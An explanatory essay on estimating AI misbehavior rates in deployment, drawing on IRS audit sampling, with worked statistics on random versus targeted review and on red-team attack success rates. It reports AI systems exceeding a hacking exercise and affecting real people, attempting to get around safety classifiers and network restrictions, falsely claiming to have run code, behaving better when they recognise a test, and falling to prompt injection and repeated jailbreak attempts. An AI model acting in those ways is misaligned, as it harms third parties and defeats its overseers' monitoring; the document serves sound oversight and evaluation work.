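# Measuring how often AI systems misbehave when inspections are targeted: lessons from tax audits

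## What tax audits show about finding violations and counting them

The misbehavior rate of an AI system is the share of a stated population of its interactions in which a defined kind of misbehavior occurs, such as lying to a user or deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. No company has the staff to read all of its deployment traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks that a released model handles for its users, so reviewers inspect some of it and draw conclusions about the rest. They usually start with the conversations that look bad. This is a sensible way to find misbehavior, but conversations chosen this way are a poor guide to how much misbehavior there is in all the traffic.

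Tax agencies have had this problem for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses audits to find and collect unpaid tax, and to estimate how much unpaid tax there is, including the part it will never find. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include three IRS researchers, describes how the agency runs a separate kind of audit for each purpose.

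### Looking for money

An operational audit is one that the IRS opens because the return looks likely to yield unpaid tax. The agency most often finds such returns with a risk score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. According to the IRS's *4.1.2 Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, a computer scores every individual return, and a higher score generally means more audit potential. Headquarters sets a cutoff each year for each class of return, and local offices order returns that score above it. The IRS keeps the formulas secret; a taxpayer who knew them could prepare a return that scored below the cutoff.

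DIF uses an old-fashioned statistical method, which Henderson and colleagues describe as a modified linear discriminant analysis. This type of method gives each item on the return a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum separates returns that need a large correction from those that don't as cleanly as possible.

DIF is also far from perfect. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, checked the scores of returns filed in 2015. For most classes of return, the highest-scoring returns that revenue agents examined did not necessarily bring in more tax. In a later report, TIGTA noted that audits of returns with losses of $100,000 or more had been more productive than audits of returns DIF picked. The IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed still used DIF for most of its selections. Operational audits will rarely find violations in returns that a score like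 this ranks low.

### Looking for a rate

Research audits measure noncompliance using returns that the IRS picks at random. The IRS conducts them through its National Research Program (NRP). It sorts individual returns into groups by characteristics such as income, self-employment and tax credits, then draws at random from each group. Apart from a few set exclusions, the IRS's *4.22.5 Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026) requires examiners to open an audit on every return in the sample, even one that looks unlikely to contain errors. They must also record every correction, however small, whether it favors the government or the taxpayer. The IRS's *4.22.1 National Research Program Overview* (2023) explains that small errors matter because one sampled return can represent thousands of others, so an error on it is counted thousands of times.

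The best-known product of this work is the estimate of the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid voluntarily and on time. The IRS estimated the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, out of about $3.3 trillion owed, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS expected to recover about $68 billion of that through late payments and enforcement.

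Research audits supply only the part of the total that comes from individuals understating income tax and self-employment tax on the returns they file. People who file nothing leave no return to sample, so the IRS measures nonfiling by comparing its own records with Census surveys.

The research audits are most useful when the IRS breaks the results down. Taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of their income where employers and other third parties report it thoroughly to the IRS, and about 55 percent where there is little or no such reporting. Even a long list of tax evaders could not support that comparison, because examiners would have chosen whom to audit. The comparison also suggests that more third-party reporting could reduce misreporting without any change to audits.

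The latest tax gap projection, $696 billion for 2022, still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, as Johnson points out in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS has not yet published the update it had scheduled for fall 2025.

### Why one kind of audit struggles to do both jobs

Henderson and colleagues stress that the IRS does not use operational audits to estimate individual misreporting. The reason is easier to explain with two terms. The population is all the cases an estimate is about, such as all individual returns filed for 2014. The selection probability of a case is the chance that inspectors will pick it.

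In a research audit, the IRS sets each return's probability of selection, so it can calculate how many returns each sampled one represents. A return with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of selection represents ten thousand returns. In an operational audit, the chance depends on the return's score, the cutoff and the local office's needs that month, and for most returns it is close to zero. Using those audits to draw conclusions about returns that examiners never opened requires strong assumptions.

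Henderson and colleagues ran a simulation that gives an idea of the distortion. They treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole taxpaying public and compared different rules for choosing 600 returns a year to audit. Picking at random recovered $12.7 million, while always picking the returns with the highest predicted correction recovered $43.6 million. The average targeted return therefore owed more than three times as much as the average return overall. Even when a model used the audited returns to predict corrections on the unaudited ones, its estimate of the overall average under the targeted rule was about 16 percent off.

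The IRS also trains DIF on research audits. Operational audits supply many faulty returns, but a formula that separates bad returns from good ones needs examples of both, and the IRS overview calls audits that change nothing "just as important as cases with large adjustments". A worse problem is that operational audits mostly cover returns that the old formula already scored high. A new formula fitted to them would have the same blind spots, and these would grow as taxpayers' habits changed.

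Leaving out operational audits discards useful data. Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random audits to the training data improved their predictions. GAO reports that the IRS, whose random sample has shrunk, is exploring ways to include operational audits in the tax gap estimate. Critics also object that random audits select people who did nothing wrong. In the simulation, 53 percent of the randomly selected returns needed either no correction or one under $200, compared with 37 percent of the targeted returns.

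### A million conversations

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a model has handled 1,000,000 conversations, and a grader (an AI model or classifier that labels whether interactions contain misbehavior) flags 10,000 of them. Of the flagged conversations, 20 percent actually contain misbehavior, compared with only 0.05 percent of the other 990,000.

| | Conversations | Share that are bad | Bad conversations |
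|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 0.05% | 495 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.25% | 2,495 |

Suppose reviewers read only flagged conversations and correctly find that 20 percent of them are bad. If 0.25 percent of all the model's conversations are bad, 20 percent is eighty times too high as an estimate of the model's overall rate.

A more careful analyst might divide the 2,000 bad cases by the full million and report 0.2 percent. That is much closer to the true rate, but it leaves out the 495 bad conversations that the grader missed, about a fifth of all the bad ones. The analyst could not discover these by reviewing only the flagged conversations.

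An estimate can be wrong because of bias or chance. Bias is how far the average estimate would be from the true value if the reviewers repeated the sampling many times. Standard error is the typical size of the chance error, which depends on which cases happen to be drawn. For a random sample of *n* cases from a large population with rate *p*, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so it shrinks as the sample grows.

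Reading more of the flagged conversations doesn't reduce the bias. If the reviewers read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, they will get roughly 20 percent, with a standard error of a little over one percentage point. If they read all 10,000, the standard error falls to zero and they will get exactly 20 percent, which is still eighty times too high.

If the reviewers instead draw 10,000 conversations at random from the whole million, they should find about 25 bad ones. That gives an unbiased estimate of 0.25 percent, with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. This assumes that reviewers recognize every bad conversation they read, and tax examiners certainly miss some violations. Random sampling also finds far fewer bad conversations than the same number of readings from the flagged pile, which turned up 2,000. With only 1,000 random readings, there is about an 8 percent chance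 of finding none.

Anyone who publishes such a rate should also publish its standard error, though even the IRS doesn't do this for the tax gap. According to GAO, the agency estimates the components of the gap by different methods and has trouble combining their errors.

Figures from flagged conversations alone are no better for tracking a trend. Suppose the developer improves the grader, which now flags 5,000 conversations, 1,600 of them bad. The share of flagged conversations that are bad rises from 20 to 32 percent, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

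All of this depends on a random draw made with a real chance device, and asking an AI model to choose is no substitute. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told AI agents to send about 1 percent of customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. When the requests carried no identifier, four models chose review in none of 384 answers. The researchers then added identifiers designed to expose any hidden rule. The models chose review in 78 of 2,304 answers, and every choice fitted a simple pattern, such as a request number divisible by 100. Under a rule like that, most requests have no chance of being selected, and anyone who guesses the rule knows which ones.

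### Carrying the comparison over to AI

The parts line up fairly well.

| Tax | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Filed return | Conversation or task in deployment traffic |
| DIF score | Grader |
| Operational audit | Targeted review: inspecting real interactions because they look likely to contain misbehavior |
| Research audit | Random review: inspecting real interactions drawn by chance, each with a known probability |
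| Tax gap | Misbehavior rate |

Red-teaming, in which testers construct inputs meant to make a model misbehave, does not belong in the table because the testers create the cases themselves.

Henderson and colleagues come close to drawing this comparison in an appendix, where they apply their framework to content moderation. A platform has more posts than its moderators can check, and it wants both to take down the worst ones and to estimate how common violations are. The researchers argue that a heavily biased estimate would lead the platform to the wrong policies.

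Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, review audit systems in many fields for lessons about AI. They sort these systems partly by whether auditors examine everyone or choose targets at random, by risk or by complaint. Their main recommendation on choosing targets is a national system for reporting AI incidents. This would help find violations but would not help much in counting them, partly because, as they note, people differ in how readily they complain. Residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods, for instance, report bad street conditions less often than others do.

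Conversations with an AI model are much like posts on a platform, but the tax comparison is still an analogy and needs justification. It is inexact in at least one harmless way. The tax gap is a sum of money, so a large evasion adds more to it than a small one, while a misbehavior rate counts a rude reply and a dangerous one equally unless someone defines finer categories.

The bigger difference is that violations are much more common in tax returns than in the invented population of conversations. Nearly half of the randomly picked returns in the file that Henderson and colleagues used needed a correction of $200 or more, while only one in 400 conversations in the invented population is bad. The IRS can therefore use the same random audits to estimate noncompliance and train its risk score. A developer who reads 10,000 random conversations gets a fair estimate but only about 25 examples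 of misbehavior, which is very few for training a grader.

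## Choosing which misbehavior rate to measure, and what red-teaming can say about it

A developer who needs more than 25 examples of misbehavior can ask testers to produce them. This kind of red-teaming also yields percentages. If testers try an attack 100 times and it works 30 times, they record a success rate of 30 percent, which is easily mistaken for a misbehavior rate.

Which misbehavior rate to measure depends on what the reader wants to know. The reader may ask whether the model can misbehave in some way at all, how often it does so in ordinary use, or how often it does so under a specified attack. The answers can differ greatly, even for the same model.

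### Can it, does it, and does it under attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, which shows that it is capable of this kind of misbehavior.

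Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, but this isn't how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in everyday work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, reports that when the company monitored the model's internal use, fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single outputs from the model) contained attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic calls this comparable to the rate for Mythos 5. The two percentages count different behaviors in different units, so their ratio isn't meaningful, but the 21 percent alone would give a reader a badly wrong idea of ordinary use.

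*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates a model's capability (what it would usually succeed at if it tried) from its propensity (what it tends to do). The paper criticizes a popular shortcut for measuring propensity, which is to describe a scenario to a model, rate its answer, and treat the rating as evidence of how the model behaves in deployment.

Rates measured under attack need even more description, because they depend on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded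 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's vulnerability to prompt injection.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The 2.0 percent and the 78.6 percent come from different tests with different numbers of attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

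### The choices behind a rate

Even for ordinary use, there is no single rate to find. Someone has to decide what to count.

The choice of unit, such as messages or users, matters most often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01 percent of messages do. These are signs of distress in users rather than misbehavior by the model, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a model misbehaves in one reply out of 10,000, independently of its other replies. The chance of at least one bad reply among *k* replies is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*k*. That is 0.1 percent for a conversation with ten replies, and 2 percent for a user who receives 200 replies in a week. If the bad replies cluster in a few conversations, the share of conversations and users affected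 will be lower.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported harmful responses in four cases among 328 test prompts, or 1.2 percent. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count as a case, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24 percent to 1.2 percent. Users would care about that share because they receive responses, but Anthropic didn't publish the count needed to calculate it.

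Looking at single replies can also miss problems that develop over a conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm. The model responded harmlessly to 99.30 percent of risky single messages, but it responded appropriately in only 60 percent of whole conversations, plus or minus 14 points. Both figures are for the API, the interface developers use to build products, with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model). In Anthropic's own app, which has a system prompt, the figure for whole conversations was 94 percent. The single-message and whole-conversation tests also used different items and pass criteria, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the whole drop from 99 to 60 percent.

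Anyone measuring a misbehavior rate also has to choose which traffic to include. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They left out business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and everyone who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. They say their rates best describe the traffic that remains, so the rates may not apply to a company that runs its customer service on the API.

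A careless choice of population can change a misbehavior rate by a factor of thousands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further incidents of similar severity. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity to break into anything. A useful denominator for this kind of misbehavior would be the number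 of transcripts in which a model actually had internet access.

The measurement period matters because rates change over time. Williams and colleagues found that a category's rate often varied more during one model's life than it changed when a new model took over, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt during that time complicate the comparison. A developer who compares one week of the old model with one week of the new may mistake variation between weeks for a difference between models.

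Definitions also change over time. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its current ones because it keeps refining its categories. Even with a fixed definition, the clinicians it hired to judge responses to distressed users agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Finally, someone has to decide whether all misbehavior counts equally. Suppose that, per million conversations, model A gives 100 rude replies and 1 dangerous one, while model B gives 50 rude replies and 5 dangerous ones. B does better on a plain count, with 55 bad replies to A's 101. But if a dangerous reply counts as much as a hundred rude ones, A does better, with a score of 200 to B's 550. The weight of one hundred is a value judgment, and reviewers can't discover it by reading more conversations. Publishing a separate rate for each level of severity is usually better, because readers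 can then apply their own weights.

Stated in full, one of the rates in Williams and colleagues' study would be roughly the share of final replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attachments, held between two stated dates with users who allow OpenAI to use their data, that a GPT-5 grader labels as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. This is clumsy, but a shorter description would leave the reader unsure what was measured.

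### Why no weighting can turn a red-team result into a deployment rate

The comparison with tax audits does not extend to red-teaming. Operational audits examine real returns, even if the selection is biased. The IRS could record each return's chance of selection and give more weight to the audited returns that were less likely to be picked. This would not account for returns with no chance of selection, but the agency could fix that by giving every return at least a small chance. The same approach works for targeted review of AI conversations, because the flagged conversations are part of the traffic.

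Red-team prompts are not drawn from deployment traffic. Suppose an input *x* makes up a share *P*(*x*) of that traffic, and the model misbehaves on it with probability *h*(*x*). The misbehavior rate is the sum of *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all inputs. Testers use a different mix of inputs, *Q*(*x*), so their success rate is the sum of *Q*(*x*)*h*(*x*). To estimate the misbehavior rate from their results, an analyst would have to multiply each result by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). But nobody knows *P*(*x*) for a prompt a tester has just invented, and it is probably close to zero. Reweighting also can't account for inputs that were never tested, which include most of what users send.

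Even a perfect test score places no limit on the rate of misbehavior in deployment. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 prompts in a test about weapons, but in one coding task out of 100 it claims to have run code that it never ran. The test result of zero is correct, but it doesn't cover the false claims about code. Kaur points out more generally that harm could be concentrated in inputs that users send all the time but the test almost never includes.

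Kaur also compared the prompts in two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. The collections don't resemble ordinary use, but they may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

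An analyst could still attempt the conversion by using types of prompts instead of exact texts. Suppose a random review finds that 0.02 percent of conversations contain an attempt to use role-play to get around the model's rules, and the red team succeeds with 30 percent of its own role-play attacks. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 0.006 percent of conversations contain a successful attempt. This is a reasonable rough guess, but it assumes that ordinary users are as skilled at the attack as professional testers, and it still needs a random review to supply the 0.02 percent.

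Developers sometimes warn that error rates on hard cases don't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 mental health conversations that it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and 92 percent of the responses met the company's standards. OpenAI notes that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that representative conversations were better than such hard cases for predicting whether misbehavior would rise or fall after a release.

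### Comparing attack success rates

Attack success rates might still be useful for comparing models. If the same attack works on 40 percent of requests with the old model and 20 percent with the new one, the new one looks safer, whatever the rates in deployment are.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of this kind are unsound. They say a comparison is meaningful if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. A larger sample won't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

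One of their examples is a comparison of two methods of getting Meta's Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, an established method that adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. They generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 settings. They then used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. Even if each response has only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98 percent. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

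Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a much cruder attack on a smaller version of Llama 2. They sent plain harmful requests up to 50 times each, with response randomness set high, and succeeded at least once on 83 percent of them. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks may come from repetition.

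The success rate for one attempt also can't be scaled up to many. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The reported success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, which suggests that some scenarios were far harder to break than others. Publishing rates for several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did, is more informative than publishing either figure alone.

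The accuracy condition can fail because the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each fail half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies about 80 percent of each model's responses. If the judge tends to raise false alarms on one model and miss failures on the other, the measured failure rates can be 60 percent and 46 percent.

An apparent mistake by the judge may also be a disagreement about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let their automated evaluator determine what counted as harm.

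To see how much this matters, they ran the GCG attack on two older Llama models, using 520 harmful requests for each, and gave the same responses to eight automated evaluators. One of the researchers also labeled every response by hand. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Who judged the responses | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
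| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation checks the response for dangerous topics without using the request, so it flagged more than 30 Llama 3 responses that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The success rate also depended on the scoring cutoff. When an AI judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent if every score of 3 or more counted and 1.3 percent if only 5s did.

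The study had only one human annotator, and the HarmBench classifier's difference between the models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Six of the eight evaluators put the two models within a point of each other. With all eight, a second attack was far stronger than GCG. So large differences in attack success rates can hold up when the evaluator changes, but a difference of a few points probably shouldn't persuade anyone until a second evaluator, with a stated definition of harm, has confirmed it.

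### What one success proves

Red-teaming is still just as useful for finding out what a model can do. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism, since it doesn't try to measure anything. Once testers have made a model misbehave and reproduced the result, they know that it can, at least in that set-up. The developer can start on a fix without knowing the rate.

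Random review is bad at finding rare flaws. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only in response to an unusual phrasing that occurs in one conversation in ten million. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it. The sample will almost certainly be clean whether or not the model has the flaw, so a clean sample is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. A tester who suspects the flaw can instead try that phrasing on the model directly.

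When a red team finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) praises red teams for adapting their attacks to the system they are testing, but warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds, and the tools the model can use.

### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

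Kaur proposes a way to work out how much a failed attack is worth. Suppose the model is either unsafe or acceptable, and testers run a campaign against it, meaning one complete effort by an expert or an automated attacker. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptable. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

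(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. Someone who began with even odds should now think there is a 10 percent chance that the model is unsafe. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits. Each bit halves the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits.

If the attack is just as strong against unsafe models but also beats acceptable ones 85 percent of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failures in a row from independent campaigns are then weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating attack.

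| Success on unsafe models | Success on acceptable models | Failed campaigns | Odds of "unsafe" divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 0 |

An attack that succeeds equally often on unsafe and acceptable models provides no evidence about which kind a model is when it fails, even if its success rate is high. This is another reason to distrust attack success rates as a measure of test quality. A fixed list of prompts usually does a poor job of distinguishing the two kinds of model too. If an unsafe model misbehaves on 0.1 percent of the prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 percent, testers need about 4,400 prompts without misbehavior to get as much evidence as they would from one failed campaign of the best kind in the table.

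Kaur's arithmetic is correct and simple enough to check by hand, although Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's lab, and the result makes skilled attackers look good. But the inputs, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85, are a problem because Kaur chose them to illustrate the formula and they don't describe any real attack.

To estimate *q*₁, testers run the same attack on a positive control, a model already known to be unsafe in the relevant way, and count the successes. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If testers can only put an upper bound on *q*₀, they can use that bound in the formula to get a cautious answer.

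Testers must also count campaigns rather than prompts. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one campaign. Counting each message as an independent trial would make a failure look like a hundred times as much evidence as it is.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the calculation wrong even when the counts are correct. If the target model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it, while the positive control does not, the attack's real chance of exposing an unsafe target is lower than the measured *q*₁, and the failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula would give.

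## Dividing a review budget between random and targeted checks

Red-teaming can't measure how often a system misbehaves in deployment, so a developer who wants that rate has to review some conversations at random. Each random review leaves time for one fewer flagged conversation, and the flagged conversations contain most of the misbehavior. No single percentage is right for every program, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of random reviews and hardly at all on their share of the budget. Always giving a tenth of the budget to random review will produce too few reviews for a useful estimate in a small program and more than necessary in a large one.

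It is better to start from what the figure is for:

1. State the decision that the rate will inform, and the rate at which the decision would change.
2. Work out how precise the estimate must be to show which side of that line the true rate is on.
3. Calculate how many random reviews give that precision.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on finding cases.

### From a decision to a sample size

Suppose a developer will withdraw an update if 0.5 percent or more of conversations are bad, and expects the true rate to be about 0.25 percent. The sample must be large enough that a model at 0.25 percent usually passes and a model at 0.5 percent rarely does.

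About 4,200 random reviews are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.5 percent from a rate of 0.25 percent. At 0.5 percent, reviewers would find 21 bad conversations on average, with only a 4 percent chance of finding 13 or fewer. At 0.25 percent, they would find 10 or 11 on average, with an 83 percent chance of finding 13 or fewer. The developer can therefore decide in advance to keep the update if reviewers find no more than 13.

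The number of reviews needed depends heavily on the misbehavior rate at which the developer would withdraw the update. A threshold of 1 percent requires 800 reviews for similar protection, while a threshold of 0.3 percent, which is very close to the expected rate, requires around 70,000. Anyone who can't do that many should find this out before reviewing starts.

Often a rate has several uses and no single line. The usual approach then is to choose a standard error and solve the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n*, which gives

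*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/SE².

When misbehavior is rare, it is more natural to set the target standard error as a fraction of the rate. This relative standard error is roughly 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the number of bad cases reviewers should expect to find. So relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of bad cases found. Four cases give a relative standard error of 50 percent, 25 cases give 20 percent, and 100 cases give 10 percent.

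If the true rate of misbehavior is 0.1 percent, 4,000 random reviews find about four cases. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 20 percent takes about 25,000 random reviews, and reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 100,000.

If reviewers find no cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate may be higher than zero. They can instead use the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* when *n* random reviews find nothing. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if a random sample of 2,000 conversations contains no cases, the upper limit is 0.15 percent.

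A developer who wants to show that a rate is below 0.1 percent therefore needs 3,000 clean reviews. But this plan only works if the true rate is far below 0.1 percent. At a true rate of 0.05 percent, 3,000 reviews have only a 22 percent chance of all being clean, and at 0.01 percent the chance is 74 percent. If reviewers find one case, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4,700 reviews to make the same claim. Random samples of any practical size will miss very rare harms, so those require other methods.

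### A precision target without a decision

The US government has tried setting one precision target for very different programs. Federal agencies must estimate their improper payments, meaning payments they should not have made or made in the wrong amount. In 2018 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told them to aim for a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. If all payments were the same size, a simple random sample would need at most about 1,070 of them to achieve this.

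The target was too loose for one of the main decisions, which was whether a program's improper payments were significant. Under the law, they are significant if they exceed both 1.5 percent of the program's spending and $10 million, or if they exceed $100 million. An estimate of 2 percent, plus or minus 3 percentage points, would have met the target without showing whether the true rate was above 1.5 percent.

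The current rule, from OMB (2021), drops the fixed margin of error. Agencies must normally report an estimate with a confidence interval, but they work out the appropriate interval with a statistician, considering the program and available resources. OMB (2026) revised the circular this rule belongs to but left the rule in effect. Tailoring the margin makes sense, but it also allows an agency that is short of money to settle for an imprecise estimate.

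The old target, a margin of error of 3 percentage points, is too wide for measuring AI misbehavior. If the true rate is 0.25 percent, that margin is twelve times the rate.

OMB's 2018 guidance advised agencies making a first estimate to assume a fairly high rate when they calculated the sample size. This is cautious only if the target is a standard error of a fixed number of percentage points, because the standard error rises with the rate. If the target is a relative standard error, the cautious assumption is a low rate, since rarer cases take more reviews to find.

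### Splitting 2,000 reviews

Reviewers can estimate the rate of misbehavior more precisely from the same number of conversations if they use the grader's flags. They sample at random from the flagged and unflagged conversations separately, then average the two rates, weighting each by the size of its group.

In the invented population, 20 percent of the 10,000 flagged conversations are bad, as are 0.05 percent of the other 990,000. The overall estimate is 0.01 times the rate found among flagged conversations plus 0.99 times the rate found among the rest. If reviewers read *f* flagged and *u* unflagged conversations, its standard error is

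√(0.01² × 0.2 × 0.8/*f* + 0.99² × 0.0005 × 0.9995/*u*).

Suppose the developer can afford 2,000 reviews. The results of four ways to use them are:

| Use of the 2,000 reviews | Bad conversations found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn at random from the million | about 5 | 0.11 points |
| 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | about 200 | 0.071 points |
| 306 flagged, 1,694 unflagged | about 62 | 0.058 points |
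| 2,000 flagged | about 400 | no valid overall rate |

The true rate is about 0.25 percent, so a simple random sample's standard error of 0.11 points is nearly half the rate itself. Splitting the budget evenly between random and targeted checks cuts that error by a third and finds forty times as many bad conversations. The simple random sample does worse because it contains only about 20 flagged conversations, too few to estimate the rate precisely or to find many bad ones.

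The split of 306 and 1,694 gives the smallest standard error possible with 2,000 reviews. It comes from a formula called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ conversations with a standard deviation of *S*ₕ, its share of the reviews should be

*N*ₕ*S*ₕ / (sum of *N*ₕ*S*ₕ over all groups).

For a yes-or-no question such as whether a conversation is bad, the standard deviation within a group is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of its conversations that are bad. It is zero if all the conversations are alike and largest if half are bad. A larger group should get more reviews because an error in its estimated rate applies to more conversations. A more mixed group should also get more because a few conversations are a poorer guide to the rest.

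The flagged group has 10,000 conversations and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the product is 4,000. The unflagged group has 990,000 conversations and a standard deviation of about 0.0224, and the product is about 22,100. The flagged group's share of the reviews is 4,000 divided by the two products' sum of 26,100, or 15 percent, which is 306 reviews.

A program that aims to measure the rate of misbehavior therefore puts 85 percent of its reviews in the unflagged pile, even though reviewers should expect to find about one bad conversation there. The flagged pile is only 1 percent of the traffic, so a rough estimate of its rate is good enough. In the even split, nearly all of the standard error comes from the unflagged pile, so reading more flagged conversations would catch more misbehavior but barely reduce the error.

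The developer has to estimate the two rates before using the formula, either from last month's reviews or from a small pilot. A bad estimate raises the standard error only slightly because the formula uses square roots. If the developer believes that 0.005 percent of unflagged conversations are bad, a tenth of the true figure, the formula assigns them 1,273 reviews instead of 1,694, and the standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.064 points. The exception is an estimate of zero, because the formula would then assign no reviews to unflagged conversations and the developer would never discover the mistake.

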